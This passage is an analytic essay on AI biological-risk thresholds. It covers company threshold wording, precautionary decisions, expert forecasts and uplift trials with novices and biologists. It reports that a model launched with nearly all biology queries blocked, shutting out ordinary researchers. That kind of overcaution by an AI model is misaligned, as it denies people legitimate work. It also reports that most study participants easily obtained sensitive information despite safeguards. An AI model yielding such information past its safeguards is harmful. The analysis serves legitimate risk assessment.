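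| OpenAI | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering or synthesis without human help |
| Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI confirmed in May 2026 that the framework containing it remains the foundation of its approach.

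The lower thresholds are similar, but none includes a number. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's threshold leaves unclear whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If a million novices tried, that would be the difference between 100 successes and a million.

Anthropic rewrote its upper threshold in May 2026. The old version covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic had conceded a month before the change that many models already met this standard if it was read literally, but said that a literal reading missed the risk it had in mind.

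In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the new upper threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds much like the old threshold. The new wording may well be better, and it isn't looser in every way, because the old one required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the new wording.

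Anthropic later also placed Mythos 5.1 below the upper threshold, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision and knew of no automated test for this threshold newer than one introduced in May.

### Reached because nobody could rule it out

In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 that August. Neither company based its decision on measured harm. Anthropic called its decision provisional and precautionary, and OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the threshold.

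Both companies had lost their easiest way of ruling out the risk. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that companies used to point to biology tests on which their models did worse than experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score removes a reason for thinking that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, though it doesn't prove that the model can. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make such weapons.

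The case for acting without proof is that leaving out necessary safeguards could do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and that crossing it would add one percentage point to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people (invented numbers). The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. METR adds that safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waits for proof may need them before they are ready.

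False alarms also harm legitimate users. Anthropic launched its public model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which kept ordinary researchers, as well as anyone planning an attack, from using it for most biology work.

A more basic objection is that no outcome could show the rule to be wrong, because a year without an attack is consistent with both effective safeguards and a harmless model. A harmless model can meet the condition if the tests are weak. Anthropic has kept its later leading models in the same tier as Opus 4, so the tier no longer helps rank them by risk.

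This objection is right about outcomes, but it overstates the case against the rule. A company that acts because it cannot rule out a risk can revise its decision after a better test, and researchers have since run such a test on models from the same period as Opus 4.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest survey of expert opinion on this risk. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change under various assumptions.

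| Assumption | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers about AI's effect. The middle two rows seem to be in the wrong order, since the risk should be higher if half of non-experts can make a virus than if AI does well on a written test. The gap is small and may mean nothing, because medians from a few dozen people are noisy. But it suggests that the experts could not estimate very precisely how much risk specific abilities create.

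Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts were therefore badly wrong about timing, but it is much harder to check their forecast that the ability would raise the annual risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

Each year without such an epidemic is slightly more likely if the risk is 0.3 per cent than if it is 1.5 per cent. The ratio is 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. After n quiet years, the evidence favours the lower figure by 1.012 to the power of n:

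| Years without an epidemic of this kind | Odds in favour of 0.3% over 1.5% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 250 | 21 to 1 |

Favouring the lower figure by 20 to 1 would therefore take about 250 years without an epidemic. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, but even at 1.5 per cent a year the average wait for one is 67 years. Neither figure is likely to stay constant for that long, because AI models and safeguards change every few months. People might also disagree about whether an epidemic counted, as the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests.

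### Uplift on paper

An uplift trial tests one step toward a serious incident without waiting for an incident to occur. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then measure the uplift, which is the difference in how well the two groups perform that step.

Anthropic ran uplift trials before releasing Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices in those trials got notably better at planning how to acquire a weapon, and that this contributed to the decision to apply stricter safeguards. It also reports that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

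Anthropic also ran trials in which trained biologists wrote laboratory protocols. According to Anterola and colleagues, biologists using Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without AI, and the ratio was 1.97 in a later trial with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 as its warning level in advance. It then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

Anterola and colleagues point out that these ratios came without confidence intervals, and the differences may be noise. In an invented example with nine people in each group, average scores of 40 and 73 out of 100, and a standard deviation of 20, the ratio would be 1.82, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.3 to 2.6. A trial that small couldn't distinguish a model just below the warning level from one well above it.

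In a larger study, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of problems that allowed a comparison. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

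The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The design also had two weaknesses: ten participants alternated between having AI and not having it instead of being assigned at random, and everyone knew which condition they were in.

Anthropic ran further uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, about 1.7 times the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet. Anthropic found no plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

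### Uplift in the laboratory

The largest test of practical work, as opposed to planning, is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they learned their group.

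The participants then worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Three of these tasks formed the core of the trial. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

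| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 people (5.2%) | 5 people (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 people (68.8%) | 42 people (55.3%) | 1.25 | About 0.97 to 1.60 |
| Typical task (estimate from all five) | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The main result gives no sign that AI helped, but it rests on only nine successes. Other results were more favourable to AI. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and the group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The statistical model behind the last row gives an 85.5 per cent chance that AI helps at least a little with a typical task, but Hong and colleagues chose that model after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

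The trial was also much less sensitive than planned. Its design assumed success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates observed, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against very large uplift, but it does little to rule out moderate uplift.

This matters for Anthropic's decision about Opus 4, which was one of the models in the trial. If Opus 4 had turned most novices into competent virologists, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. But Anthropic's threshold requires only "significant" help, and every interval in the table except the one for growing cells includes a twofold gain. The trial is a reason to think the safeguards came early, but it doesn't show that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

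Small gains can also multiply over several steps, as in the cyber risk models. A 1.42-fold gain at each of five steps would produce an almost sixfold gain overall. The trial showed no such compounding, and the same statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.32-fold for the three core tasks together. But the trial left out several difficulties that a real attacker would face, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project.

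The computer-based study found much larger uplift. Its lowest plausible value, 2.63, is just above the highest plausible value for a typical laboratory task, 2.62. The two ratios measure different things, but both studies used models from the same period, so better models can't explain much of the gap. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions. The models often gave incorrect details for one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

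The trial may also understate what AI could do for a more skilled user. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped diagnose what had gone wrong. But people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. A trial with experienced biologists would help settle this, but nobody appears to have published one done in a laboratory.

The tested models were soon out of date. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and METR counts four new frontier models in those weeks. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In an article by one of the trial's senior authors, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, though later ones should be faster.

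### How the forecasts of the trial turned out

The laboratory trial also tested the forecasters. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 generalist forecasters with strong records ("superforecasters"), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

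| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected AI to help more than it did. The virologists, who knew most about the work, overestimated its help the most. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the virologists' larger error could be partly due to chance.

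After learning the results, 65 of the respondents reconsidered the risk of a major outbreak caused by humans in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The direction is sensible, but the change is small compared with the original disagreement, as the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed in the second round, but respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some may have moved towards the group.

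In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI had done that by the time of the second survey, yet the median starting estimate was 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier survey's estimate without that assumption. The two panels were different, and new safeguards may have reassured some people. But the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so its estimates should have been higher if anything. People may not be good at predicting how much a future event will change their minds.

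Respondents also forecast the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. A trial would need about 800 people in each group, ten times as many as the original, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small. A much larger difference would be easy to detect and would affect the risk estimates. If 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median respondent would put the outbreak risk at 0.7 per cent.

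### Why a good track record may not help

When experts disagree this widely, a natural response is to trust those who have been right before, as Cooke's method for weighting experts does. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this with its 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters on threats to humanity. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers.

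Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. Over all the questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate.

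The institute then compared people's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, such as human extinction by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate forecasters would therefore give an assessor roughly the same long-run estimates as the least accurate. With 169 people, chance can move a correlation by about 0.15 either way, so there could still be a weak relationship.

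People who forecast short-run questions accurately may still be better at long-run ones, but nobody can check this yet. Their short-run record gives no reason to prefer a high estimate of the risk to a low one.

The choice of questions also affects which forecasters look skilled. Superforecasters did worse than experts on questions about AI tests, where change was fast, and better on questions about the laboratory trial, where AI made little difference. A habit of expecting small changes would explain both results. In the tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

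Forecasters can score well on rare disasters by always putting the risk at zero, even though that is wrong. If the true risk of an epidemic is 1.5 per cent a year, someone who says zero every year has an 86 per cent chance of a perfect record after a decade. Someone who correctly says 1.5 per cent would score slightly worse over a decade without an epidemic.

### No numerical floor for biological risk

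Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' vague wording with a common minimum standard, as they had for cyber risk, but concluded that there is too little biological evidence to support a numerical one. For cybercrime, there are at least some data on how many attacks occur, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. For sophisticated biological attacks, the recorded number in modern times is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often they succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical.

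They also looked for a test that could stand in for the chance of success, as a simulated company network does for hacking. They found no test that was hard enough for current models, accepted across companies, and broad enough to cover the whole process from planning to attack. Written tests cover planning best, but AI already scores near the maximum on them. The practical stages have few tests or none.

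They instead propose a threshold to work toward. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates many times. A model would need stronger safeguards if, at the 90th percentile of the results, it multiplied the chance of success by more than a set factor, such as 2. The increase would have to come mainly from the practical stages, because they are the main obstacle.

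That last condition is debatable. If a practical stage succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and AI raises the chance of good planning from 40 to 80 per cent, the chance of getting through both stages rises from 0.04 to 0.08 per cent. The expected harm doubles, just as it would if the practical stage had become twice as likely to succeed. A standard that dismisses this increase because the risk is still tiny should use the absolute risk, which nobody knows.

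The proposed standard is also set for pandemic-scale attacks, while California's legal definition of a catastrophe starts at 50 deaths. A model could therefore make smaller attacks much easier without reaching the standard. The research organisation FAR.AI is leading a group that is working on better estimates for the EU, and SaferAI is in charge of the risk modelling. Those estimates could replace some of the guesses about individual stages, though Anterola and colleagues accept that nothing can validate the estimates against attacks that have never happened.
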